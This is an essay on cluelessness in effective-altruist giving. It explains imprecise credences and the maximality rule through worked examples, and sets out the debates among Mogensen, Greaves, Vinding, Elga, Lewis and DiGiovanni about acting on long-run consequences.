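Prasad and colleagues also found that 38 per cent of the tests reaffirmed the practice, with the rest inconclusive. These failure rates are high for treatments already in use, but researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Most practices are never tested this way. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11 per cent of the main American heart guidelines rest on the best grade of evidence.

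The figures are even less informative about effects over centuries. A medical reversal usually means that a treatment was useless, as when hip protectors failed to prevent fractures in old people, rather than harmful. But some treatments did worse than the alternative. Among patients whose hearts had stopped, 3.1 per cent left hospital with good brain function after a machine compressed their chests, compared with 7.5 per cent after compression by hand. If 40 per cent of practices do nothing and the rest each do one unit of good, an untested practice still has an expected value of 0.6 units. That kind of calculation can't reassure us when the later effects might be a hundred times larger than the benefit and could be good or bad.

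Medical trials also mostly test whether a treatment has its intended effect over months or a few years, by comparing patients with a control group. Arsenic poisoning from tube wells in Bangladesh was a side effect that took years to appear. The wells might well have looked like a success in a three-year trial that measured only diarrhoea.

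## Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

Experiments, forecasts and the history of earlier projects don't give a donor a good estimate of how likely bednets are to do more good than harm over the next thousand years. She could still pick a number, and Greaves imagines a sceptic who thinks a rational donor need do no more than this. On this view, each of us settles on some credences, by whatever means, and then chooses the act with the higher expected value. Two donors with the same evidence may then reach opposite conclusions, and neither has any rational basis for feeling uneasy about her choice.

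Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right, but she explores a different view, on which the donor should stay neutral between all the credences that her evidence supports equally well. For example, the donor has no reason to give the long-run effects a 50 per cent chance of being good rather than 49 or 51 per cent, though the difference could change the sign of the donation's expected value.

### Refusing to name one probability

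To model this neutrality, philosophers represent the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a definite probability to every relevant proposition. They call the set her representor, and her credence in a proposition imprecise if the functions assign it different probabilities.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg that shows how the model works. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every function in the representor gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. These two always add up to 2/3, so a function that gives black 1/6 must give yellow 1/2. Besides a range for each proposition, then, a representor specifies how the probabilities vary together, which matters when one compares acts.

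Having an imprecise credence is different from being unsure what the chance of something is. Mogensen borrows an example from James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin biased towards its black side, there is another with an equal bias towards its grey side. The chance that the drawn coin lands grey could be almost anything, but your credence in grey should be exactly 1/2, because the possible biases balance.

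In *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, an online discussion, one participant would reduce every range to a single number. Given a forecast of 10 to 40 per cent and no view about which end is more likely, they would weight the ends equally and use 25 per cent. The reply is that this is an objection to imprecise credences themselves, not to any rule for acting on them. Averaging requires weights. Joyce's urn example provides them, but someone with imprecise credences about bednets thinks her evidence doesn't provide any.

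A precise credence can also be easy to change. Compare Joyce's coin with one that has landed on each side about equally often in a million tosses. Your credence in grey should be 1/2 for both. Now suppose each coin is tossed once more and lands grey. Your credence that the next toss will land grey should barely move for the tested coin, but if every bias was equally common in the urn, it should rise to 2/3 for Joyce's coin. Before that toss, however, you should accept a bet on either coin at slightly better than even odds. Someone whose credence runs from 0.4 to 0.6 has no such clear reason to accept.

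### How the maximality rule works

An agent whose representor contains more than one probability function can't simply maximise expected value, since an act may have a different expected value under each function. Under the maximality rule, she should prefer one act to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every function. She may choose any available act unless she prefers another available act to it.

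Suppose a donation brings a direct benefit of 10 and has a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. The donor's credence that the long-run effect will be good runs from 0.49 to 0.51. If p is the probability that one function gives to the good effect, the expected value of donating under that function is

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990.

This is −10 when p is 0.49 and +30 when p is 0.51. Doing nothing has a value of 0 under every function, so donating is better under some functions and worse under others. The two acts are incomparable. Raising the direct benefit raises both ends of the range by the same amount:

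| Direct benefit | Range of expected value | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to +30 | Incomparable |
| 15 | −5 to +35 | Incomparable |
| 20 | 0 to +40 | Not better under every function |
| 21 | +1 to +41 | Better |

Adding 5 to the direct benefit does not change the verdict, nor does doubling the benefit to 20, because the two acts are then equally good when p is 0.49. The verdict changes only if the direct benefit exceeds 20. If the donor had a precise credence of 0.495, donating with the original benefit of 10 would be exactly as good as doing nothing, and any extra benefit would make donating better.

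The threshold depends on the size of the long-run effect. If that effect were +1 million or −1 million, the direct benefit would have to exceed 20,000. Better evidence that narrowed the credence to between 0.499 and 0.501 would lower the threshold in the original case from 20 to 2.

Two acts can be comparable even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose two charities have direct benefits of 10 and 15 and would have the same long-run effect. Their expected values range from −10 to +30 and from −5 to +35, but the second charity is better by 5 under every credence function, so the donor should prefer it. Maximality can therefore rank two bednet charities that differ only in cost. Charities whose long-run effects differ are harder to rank.

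### Make-A-Wish and the Against Malaria Foundation

Mogensen applies the rule to charities that most people would find easy to rank. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. Its best-known treat let a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia play Batman's sidekick in the streets of San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500, according to GiveWell's estimate in 2018. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good may nevertheless give to Make-A-Wish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

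1. The donor is an impartial altruist and has no other aim.
2. Under any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that a rational donor will have imprecise credences, and Make-A-Wish will have the higher expected value under at least one function in her representor.
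4. For all we know, the maximality rule is correct.
5. If it is, she need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, and may give to either.

The first premise describes the donor, and the second rests on how much is at stake if humanity dies out. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, lowering the risk by one in ten thousand trillion is worth as much as one life. Saving children from malaria may change the size of the population, the pace of innovation and the strain on the environment, and any of these could change the risk by more than that.

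The third premise is the most open to dispute, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove it. It can't be derived from the principle that our credences should cover every chance our evidence leaves open, because Joyce's coin is a counterexample to that principle. Mogensen relies on an intuition about how spread out the donor's credences should be, and thinks that those who deny it have the burden of proof. The premise seems hard to reject for anyone who accepts imprecise credences and figures like Bostrom's, because they would have to say that no reasonable credence function assigns humanity even a slightly lower chance of survival if the donor gives to bednets rather than to Make-A-Wish.

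Mogensen doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He argues that we can't rule it out, because every rival he knows of also has serious faults, and that we should therefore avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. That last step is weak, because we can be fairly confident that one charity is better even if a theory we haven't refuted implies otherwise. His argument does show that a donor who prefers the Against Malaria Foundation for its total effects has to reject one of his premises.

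Real donors have more than two options, which raises a further difficulty. A function that ranks Make-A-Wish higher because it counts population growth as harmful will probably rank a good family-planning charity higher still. Make-A-Wish might therefore not be the best option under any function. Maximality can still permit donating to it, because family planning would have to be better under every function, including those that count population growth as good. Mogensen considers this one of the rule's faults.

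He expects the same result for GiveWell's other leading charities. He also doubts that maximality would require donors to fund efforts to prevent human extinction, since there is little evidence that such efforts work. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long run seriously, does not understate our uncertainty, and still supports the way effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) usually rank causes. Even so, he is inclined to believe those rankings.

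In *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, Buhler (2025) complains that Mogensen doesn't justify this inclination. Mogensen compares his position to believing something despite a sceptical argument one can't answer. The comparison doesn't help much, because someone who can't refute scepticism about the external world still has a lifetime of experience to rely on, while nobody has observed the total effects of a charity. Buhler also thinks Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out considerations nobody has discovered yet.

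### What Greaves's criteria imply about discomfort

A donor who may permissibly give to either charity might be expected to feel relieved. Greaves wants to explain why people in her position often feel uncomfortable instead, and compares three criteria for when an act is permissible:

- On the liberal criterion, an act is permissible if no other available act has a higher expected value under every function. This amounts to the maximality rule.
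- On the restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no other available act has a higher expected value under any function.
- On the supervaluational criterion, an act is determinately permissible if no other act does better under any function, and determinately impermissible if some other act does better under each function. In all other cases, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

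When the donation in the worked example has a direct benefit of 10, the liberal criterion permits both donating and doing nothing, and the restrictive criterion permits neither. On the supervaluational criterion, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. With a direct benefit of 21, all three criteria require donating.

Greaves thinks the liberal criterion makes the donor too much like Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. Most people in the ass's position would pick one without distress. If both of the donor's options are simply permissible, she should be able to do the same.

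Greaves thinks the restrictive criterion explains her discomfort no better. It puts her in a dilemma, since it implies that whatever she does is wrong. But familiar moral dilemmas are painful because each option involves something terrible, such as killing an innocent person. Neither donating nor keeping the money has to involve anything like that. And if all she knows is that both options are impermissible, she might as well pick one at random.

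Greaves finds the supervaluational criterion the most promising. Greaves tentatively suggests that a donor who wants to do what is permissible feels discomfort because she has to make a definite choice when there is no definite fact about which choices are permissible. The philosopher Robbie Williams calls this discomfort "angst" and argues that knowing that an act is indeterminately permissible is not enough to produce it.

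Her objection to the liberal criterion also seems too strong. The criterion gives the donor's options the same status as the ass's, but their situations differ. An extra handful of hay would settle the ass's choice, whereas an extra benefit of 5 does not settle the donor's. The ass also knows that it loses nothing by choosing either pile, while some of the donor's credence functions imply that donating does a great deal of harm and others imply that keeping the money forgoes a great deal of good. That could make the donor uncomfortable even if she is certain that both options are permissible.

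### Outliers and sudden reversals

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, from the EA Forum's August 2026 competition, criticises maximality in detail. Vinding accepts that an act is better if it has higher expected value under every probability function in the set, but he holds that we can have an impartial reason to favour an act that doesn't meet this standard. He points out that the formal rule covers only what to prefer and what is permissible, so the claim that we have no such reason needs a separate argument.

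One of Vinding's objections concerns outliers. Suppose act A has a much higher expected value than B on all but one of the functions in a representor, and a slightly lower one on the last. Under maximality, A is then not preferred to B. In one of his examples, a group of beings faces lifelong torture. Doing nothing would certainly prevent none of the torture, while the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of it to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. Mogensen and David Thorstad had already objected in 2022 that rules of this kind allow a single function to block a recommendation.

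Vinding also objects that tiny differences can change the verdict. If an act's lowest expected value rises from just below zero to just above it, maximality goes from no preference to a full preference, even if the highest expected value stays at a million. Moving the edge of the set of credences slightly can have the same effect. With a direct benefit of 20.1 in the worked example, donating is better than doing nothing because its lowest expected value is 0.1. If the lowest credence were 0.4899 instead of 0.49, the lowest expected value would be −0.1 and the acts would be incomparable. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes between those two credences, and defenders of representors accept that the edges of these sets are vague.

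Any rule that gives a yes-or-no answer has a threshold where its verdict changes, but Vinding's objection is stronger than a general complaint about thresholds. Someone with precise credences switches from keeping her money to giving it when the expected value of giving crosses zero, and at that point she loses almost nothing in expectation by choosing wrongly. At maximality's threshold, the choice hardly matters according to one function, but donating is better by 40 according to another.

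Vinding thinks the problem arises in ordinary decisions too. If exotic possibilities prevent the probability functions from ever agreeing on which option is better, maximality can't even recommend taking precautions against serious injury. If the functions agree when only the near future is considered, then at some point looking slightly further ahead must turn a clear preference into no preference. He would rather let betterness come in degrees. On one measure he suggests, donating in the worked example is better to degree 0.5 if the direct benefit is 10, and to degree 0.75 if it is 15.

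A defender of maximality replied in the comments that the objection misunderstands what a representor is. On this view, each function in the set is one admissible way of making the evidence precise. A function less plausible than another would not belong in the set, so there is no reason to treat the dissenting function as an outlier. Vinding answered that we can already tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if plausibility came in only those two degrees.

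The defender is right that "all but one" is not significant by itself. Counting functions, or measuring how much of the set they fill, requires a scale, and the choice of scale can be arbitrary, as it can for the principle of indifference. But this doesn't fully answer the torture example, which relies on how much is at stake under each function rather than on a count. The defender also replies that one can have reasons to prevent torture that don't depend on comparing total consequences. That may explain why most people would act, but Vinding objects to maximality as an account of impartial reasons, and impartial reasons alone seem to favour acting.

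Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the essay shared second place and that the judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. Mogensen called the concerns about maximality important, but noted that the rule is meant to answer a yes-or-no question and was unsure how to understand answers that come in degrees. Clifton suggested in the comments that betterness might itself be vague, which would remove the sudden jump, though anyone making a decision would still have to draw a line.

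DiGiovanni had some sympathy with the criticism but doubted that it would help with real decisions. When he tries to weigh all of an act's consequences, he sees no reason to think that the best plausible expected value is further from zero than the worst. If he is right, a rule that compares the two gives no clear answer either. Vinding replied that such a rule would leave fewer choices indeterminate than maximality does, and that the arguments for some strategies are stronger than those against them.

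This matters more for Mogensen's comparison of charities than the outlier objection does. In the torture example, the worst case is trivial and the best is enormous. With bednets, the credence functions that count against donating may imply losses as large as the gains the others imply. A rule that ignored narrow dissent would still have to handle disagreement that large.

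## The case for acting on a precise best guess

A donor with a single credence function can compare any two charities. Her estimates of their long-run effects may be rough, but one option will have the highest expected value unless there is a tie. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people have precise credences about everything, even where it seems absurd to name a number. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think this evidence supports only a range of credences that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 10 to 80 per cent, but Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would still have a precise credence.

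His view allows that two people with the same evidence could rationally settle on 30 and 60 per cent, as long as each settles on a number. So it requires a donor to have a best guess and act on it, but doesn't specify what her guess should be.

### Elga's two bets

Suppose H is the claim that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers someone Bet A on H and, as soon as she answers, Bet B. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, cares only about money, and will not change her opinion about the rain between the two offers.

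| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at credence p | Range if p runs from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Bet B only | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | +$5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with a precise credence accepts Bet A if her credence is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. Suppose instead that her credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and she follows the maximality rule. She may refuse Bet A, because its expected value is negative under some of her probability functions, and she may refuse Bet B for the same reason. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although accepting both would have earned her $5 whatever the weather.

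Elga's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets.
2. If imprecise credences are rational, there must be a plausible rule for acting on them.
3. Permissive rules, such as maximality, allow her to refuse both bets.
4. Strict rules, such as betting as if one's credence were the midpoint of the range, fix exact betting odds. If the evidence can fix exact odds, there is little reason to deny that it can fix an exact credence.
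5. Other rules allow her to refuse Bet B on its own but not after she has refused Bet A, although nothing she cares about differs between the two situations.
6. So there is no plausible rule, and imprecise credences are not rational.

Donors could face a similar pair of choices. Suppose bednets and family planning each do 10 units of direct good, and their effects on population are equal and opposite, so that one does 1,000 units of long-run good and the other 1,000 units of long-run harm. Maximality permits a donor who can't tell which is which to refuse to fund either. But funding both would certainly do 20 units of good, because the long-run effects would cancel.

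Other researchers later pointed out a mistake in Elga's argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that the bets don't refute the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead sees that she will refuse Bet B if she refuses Bet A, but will accept it if she accepts Bet A, because the two bets together guarantee a gain. She therefore accepts both. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Looking ahead doesn't help someone who follows maximality, because Bet B is optional for her whether or not she has accepted Bet A.

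She could instead apply maximality to whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both by $5 under every probability function, so she can rule out refusing both before the first offer. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B, and in another she faces only Bet B. The possible gains and losses are the same in both situations, but the plan requires her to accept Bet B only in the first. Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, unless breaking plans bothers her. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make sequences of choices.

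There may also be a reply to Elga's argument that doesn't involve plans. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. Greaves's supervaluational criterion suggests how this could work. No single credence makes it permissible to refuse both bets, so at least one refusal is definitely wrong, though it is indeterminate which. Bet B then has the same status in both of Sally's situations. This explains what is wrong with refusing both bets, but it gives Sally little help when she has to decide.

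Even if Elga's argument succeeded, it would be little help to a clueless donor. She would need a precise credence, but either 0.49 or 0.51 would meet that requirement, and the two may lead her to opposite acts. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an EA Forum post that summarises Elga's paper, concludes from the paper that DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness is no cause for concern. Elga's argument does remove one step of DiGiovanni's, but it gives the donor no reason to trust the credence she adopts.

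### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than if she had made none, even though she is willing to make each one. Defenders of precise credences argue that anyone who finds some options incomparable is vulnerable to a money pump.

The donor in the earlier example found doing nothing incomparable with giving to either of two charities, which had the same long-run effect but direct benefits of 15 and 10. Suppose she has pledged her money to the better charity. Under maximality, she may withdraw the pledge, since doing nothing is no worse than keeping it. She may then pledge the money to the other charity, since that is no worse than doing nothing. She now supports a charity that is worse than her original choice by 5 under every function.

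She can also miss a chance to end up better off. Suppose she begins with the weaker charity and can reach the better one only by first withdrawing her pledge. If she refuses any trade that looks worse under even one function, she will never withdraw it and will miss a guaranteed improvement. A commenter on *Why not subagents*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the fault lies in this short-sighted rule, which people with incomplete preferences don't have to follow.

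DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives two replies to money pump arguments. In some money pumps, the agent is free to make the trades that leave her worse off but never prefers to make them. In others, she can protect herself by taking her earlier options into account. For example, a donor who remembers giving up the better charity can refuse to end up with one that is certainly worse. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems meant to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid strategies that are certainly worse than some alternative.

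The drawback is that the donor's history then affects what she may do. Someone who has never pledged money to the better charity may choose the weaker one over doing nothing, while someone who has just given up the better one may not. Elga would object, as he does in Sally's case. Both arguments therefore rely on the premise that what a rational person may do now depends only on the consequences still open to her.

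Much of that premise's appeal comes from cases where people are wrong to let the past influence them, such as sitting through a dreadful film because the ticket was expensive. The donor's case is different because her expected values don't rank either remaining option above the other. She can base her decision on her past choices without acting against any preference, and doing so saves her from a certain loss. Money pumps show that someone with imprecise credences has to remember what she has turned down, which seems a modest requirement.

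### Hare's boxes and incomparable lives

Another group of arguments concerns incomparable outcomes rather than imprecise credences. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers two prizes that someone can't rank, even after a small improvement to one of them. A fair coin has determined which prize is in which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains an extra dollar. Hare asks whether she should take the box with the dollar.

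Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prizes goes in which of two boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. There is a simple argument that someone choosing between the boxes should prefer the one with the dollar, because both give her an equal chance of either prize and that one adds a dollar. But she also knows that if she could look inside, she wouldn't prefer that box, whichever way the coin fell, because a dollar is not enough to make either prize better than the other. If she should defer to what she would prefer with more information, she doesn't need to prefer that box now. Philosophers call the view that she should defer in this way deferentialism.

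The puzzle would disappear if all prizes were comparable, which gives some reason to doubt that prizes can be incomparable. But rejecting deferentialism also solves it. Hare cautiously favours choosing the option with the best prospects, a view he calls Prospectism. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* notes that critics object to this view because it can require a choice that cannot turn out better than the alternative.

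Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, offer a stronger argument that doesn't assume deferentialism. They suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable for the person living it, and that a slight improvement to the artist's life doesn't change this. A coin toss then determines the lives of two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first is an artist, the second a banker | The first is a banker, the second an artist |
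| Lottery 2 | Both are artists with slightly improved lives | Both are bankers |

Lottery 2 seems better because it gives each person the same half chance of being a banker as Lottery 1, and a half chance of a better artist's life than Lottery 1 offers. But neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, since they are all incomparable. Under Tarsney and colleagues' principle of Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, so Lottery 2 is not better. They conclude that anyone who believes some lives are incomparable has to give up one of two very plausible principles.

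Negative Dominance is easier to give up than it first appears. Suppose that on one reasonable way of valuing lives, an artist's life is worth 100 and a banker's 80, and on another the values are reversed. The improvement to the artist's life is worth 1. On the first valuation, Lottery 1 always yields 180, while Lottery 2 yields either 202 or 160, an average of 181. On the second, Lottery 1 still yields 180, while Lottery 2 yields either 162 or 200, again an average of 181. Lottery 2 is therefore better by 1 on average on both valuations, although which of its outcomes is the good one depends on the valuation. Tarsney and colleagues themselves think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the natural move for people who explain incomparability in this way, though it means abandoning deferentialism.

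Anyone who accepts maximality can give this reply, because maximality already compares options under every function separately. Maximality also recommends the box with the extra dollar, if we model the incomparable prizes in the same way. More importantly, a donor can have imprecise credences about bednets while thinking that every possible future is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. Arguments against incomparable outcomes don't apply to her, because her problem is that she doesn't know which future her donation will bring about.

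### Fragile credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis accepts that charity's long-run effects pose a serious problem, but thinks the problem would remain even if we knew that all credences should be precise. Lewis thinks the problem lies in how easily a credence would change. A credence is resilient if more thought or evidence would hardly change it, and fragile if they would probably change it a lot. A credence of one half is resilient for the coin tossed a million times and fragile for Joyce's coin.

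On Lewis's account, the uncertainty in simple cluelessness is resilient. No amount of study will tell anyone whether crossing the road now rather than later leads to better people being born. In complex cluelessness, the credences that matter are fragile. Lewis thinks economic growth in poor countries is probably good for the long-run future, but he expects that an hour, a week or a decade of further thought would change his estimate. He can't say in which direction, because if he expected to become more optimistic, he should be more optimistic already.

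Lewis describes a donor who thinks about the long-run effects of bednets for a few minutes and then concludes that they balance out. She should act on that answer if those few minutes were all she had, or if she had reached it after a thousand years of thought. Her mistake is to stop thinking so early about such an important question. The fragility of an estimate is therefore a reason to investigate further where that seems likely to help, not to suspend judgement.

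This explains why a donor might feel uneasy about a number she has just made up, and why it can be a mistake to spend years refining estimates of deaths prevented while guessing at everything else. But it doesn't explain why she might still feel clueless after a long investigation. Lewis says that if the long-run questions proved hopeless, or if every new consideration reversed the last, we could be roughly indifferent, as in simple cases. His own view doesn't seem to support this, because if her precise estimate still favours bednets after her research, she should give to bednets, however hopeless further research would be.

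Lewis also argues that imprecise credences can make it impossible to learn. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible prior about it in her representor. One function treats the coin as though it had landed tails a million times. After 1,000 heads in a row, that function still gives heads a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, and functions that respond even more slowly to evidence give it less. Her credence in heads therefore still covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Similarly, a few such functions could keep a donor undecided about how bednets affect population growth, even after many studies and a systematic review had agreed on the direction of the effect.

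The obvious reply is to exclude functions that respond too little to evidence, and this seems right for the coin. Lewis objects that it is ad hoc to choose functions because they would respond to the evidence we expect to get. It is also harder to say which functions respond too little when the question is whether population growth is good over a thousand years, since there is very little evidence that could change anyone's view.

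### The arbitrariness objection

The main objection to a precise best guess is that it commits a donor to one way of weighing the considerations when her evidence supports many others equally well. DiGiovanni's example is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. After a lot of thought, someone may find that her evidence favours neither side, yet not think the two sides are equally strong.

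He supports this with a test like the one for incomparable options. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If someone is exactly balanced between the two sides and gives some weight to the signatories' opinion, another 6,000 signatures should tip her towards thinking that a pause would help. If this seems wrong, she was not exactly balanced. The test isn't conclusive, because she might also have a precise credence somewhat below one half, and a few thousand more signatures would be too weak to raise it above one half.

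Defenders of precision can reply that people find some credences in the range more plausible than others, and should average them into one, giving the more plausible ones more weight. DiGiovanni answers that these judgments of plausibility often conflict too, and that nothing determines how to weigh them against each other. Giving every credence function equal weight brings back the problem of partitions, since averaging the final probabilities may give a different result from averaging the assumptions behind them.

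A more serious reply is that ranges are arbitrary too. If 0.55 is arbitrary, so is 0.4 to 0.7, which requires choosing two numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni admits this but thinks the range is less arbitrary. Whether he is right depends on how much the choice of numbers affects the verdict. In the earlier example of a donation with a direct benefit of 10 and long-run effects of +1,000 or −1,000, a donor with a credence of 0.494 should keep her money and one with 0.496 should give it away. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.45 to 0.55 give the same verdict as each other. The exact endpoints matter only when one of them is close to the break-even credence of 0.495.

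DiGiovanni thinks that a donor can act without believing a single number. The number she would name if forced need not be what she believes, and she can choose on other grounds, such as a duty not to cause harm. Those other grounds don't help an altruist whose only aim is to do the most good. But maximality lets her follow her best guess, because an act with the highest expected value under one probability function in her representor can't be worse than another act under all of them. For her, the dispute is about whether acting on her guess is the only reasonable choice, and whether she could fault someone who gave to Make-A-Wish instead.

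### Guesses slightly better than chance

Lewis thinks she could, because even a poor guess is worth acting on if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a donation will do either 1 million units of long-run good or 1 million of harm, and a donor's guesses about which are right 50.1 per cent of the time. Acting on a guess that the effects will be good gains her, on average,

0.501 × 1,000,000 − 0.499 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 units,

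which is far more than a direct benefit of 10. If her guesses are right only 49.9 per cent of the time, she loses 2,000.

Lewis's evidence comes from his own political forecasting. In December 2017, knowing almost nothing about the details, he gave a 10 per cent chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro by the end of 2018. None did. His average Brier score across many such questions was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and because these scores add up the errors for "yes" and "no", answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. Many of his forecasts were snap judgements based on long chains of doubtful inference. Lewis argues that guesses about the far future differ from them only in degree, so they too should be better than nothing.

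This is good evidence that quick, precise guesses can be informative even when the forecaster can't fully justify them. DiGiovanni accepts something like this but questions how far it extends. Political questions resemble earlier ones whose answers we know, but nobody has checked a forecast about the next thousand years. Small uncertainties also combine. If an effect depends on three independent steps, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of all three lies between 0.064 and 0.216, a more than threefold range. He adds that two decimal places may be informative in politics, but rare events in the far future could require three or more.

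He also points out that intuition can do worse than chance, as it did for the undergraduate forecasters Tetlock studied, and he cites studies of overconfidence among stock market forecasters. But Lewis cites later research in which untrained people did better than chance. Whichever result is more typical, both come from questions whose answers researchers could check.

The same problem affects the claim that precise credences lead to better decisions. This claim has a clear meaning in a forecasting tournament, because we learn who was right. For effects over a thousand years, we would have to judge decisions by their expected value, and DiGiovanni objects that this requires a probability distribution, which is what the two sides disagree about. The economist Philip Trammell suggests that guesses about any hard question are no better than random until we have thought about it for some period,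 which could be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis thinks the forecasting record is evidence that this period is short, but the record can't show how long it is for questions that nobody has ever seen answered.

Lewis's argument therefore depends on the premise that a donor's guess about long-run effects is more likely to be right than wrong. A donor who accepts this premise already has a credence above one half that the charity she favours has better long-run effects. A donor with imprecise credences about those effects will probably also have imprecise credences about how reliable her guesses are, so she has no reason to accept the premise unless evidence from forecasts over shorter periods persuades her.

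## Consequences nobody has thought of

Lewis's political forecasts concerned questions with a short list of possible answers. Someone who gives a referendum a 10 per cent chance may be badly wrong, but she knows which outcome she is assigning a probability to. Nobody has a complete list of what a donation might lead to over the next thousand years, and the outcomes we fail to list may matter more than all the ones we think of.

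Sometimes nobody has thought of an outcome that an action could have. This problem, called unawareness, goes beyond uncertainty about which of the outcomes people have thought of will occur. Midgley could hardly have given a low probability to CFCs damaging the ozone layer, because he had not thought of the possibility.

In other cases, people have thought of an outcome but too coarsely to evaluate it. A donor may realise that bednets could lead to a larger population in 2300, but a larger population is compatible with a vast number of different futures. Its expected value is the average value of those futures, weighted by how likely each would be given a larger population. If every such future were worth either +1,000 or −1,000 units, and the probability of a good one were 50 per cent, the average would be zero. If the probability were 55 per cent, the average would be +100. The donor can't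 work out this average without some idea of what the futures are.

Nearly every outcome people consider is coarse to some degree. "Rain tomorrow" covers countless futures, but they are all about equally wet, and how wet it gets is all that matters to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. An impartial altruist has a harder task because she cares about everything that happens to anyone.

### The catch-all outcome

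Decision theorists often represent the outcomes an agent hasn't thought of as a single extra outcome, called the catch-all. She then has to assign it a probability and a value, as she does for any other outcome.

Suppose that donating is better than keeping the money by 10 units on average if one of the listed outcomes occurs, and that the catch-all has a probability of 0.1 whatever the donor does. Let d be the average difference that donating makes if the catch-all occurs. The overall advantage of donating is then

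0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × d = 9 + 0.1d,

which is negative if d is below −90. If every reasonable value of d lies between −50 and 50, the advantage is between 4 and 14, and the donor needn't know more. If d could reasonably be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the advantage is between −91 and 109.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss one way to narrow the range in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), drawing on work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. The agent looks at how the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions turned out. A regulator considering a new industrial chemical might find that the surprises from earlier chemicals were mostly bad, and value the catch-all accordingly.

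In a 2021 talk on unawareness and longtermism, the philosopher Joe Roussos pointed out that it is hard to give the catch-all a value at all. Past decisions offer little help with the long run, because nobody knows the total effects of any of them. The indirect evidence also conflicts. The history of technology gives some reason to expect that unforeseen harms outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people may think of reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, in which case the outcomes they have missed would be better than average.

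### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni developed his argument in a series of essays in 2025, and DiGiovanni restated it in June 2026 as three premises and a conclusion. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Normative premise: to be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial altruistic grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
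2. Conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect the idealised value of A to be higher than that of B, lower or equal. The acts are then incomparable.
3. Empirical premise: our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.
4. So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds.

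The idealised self in the normative premise has our evidence but can reason far better than we can. In *AMA* (July 2026), an online question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni said that this self need not use expected value and could add up all or most of the possible consequences in another way.

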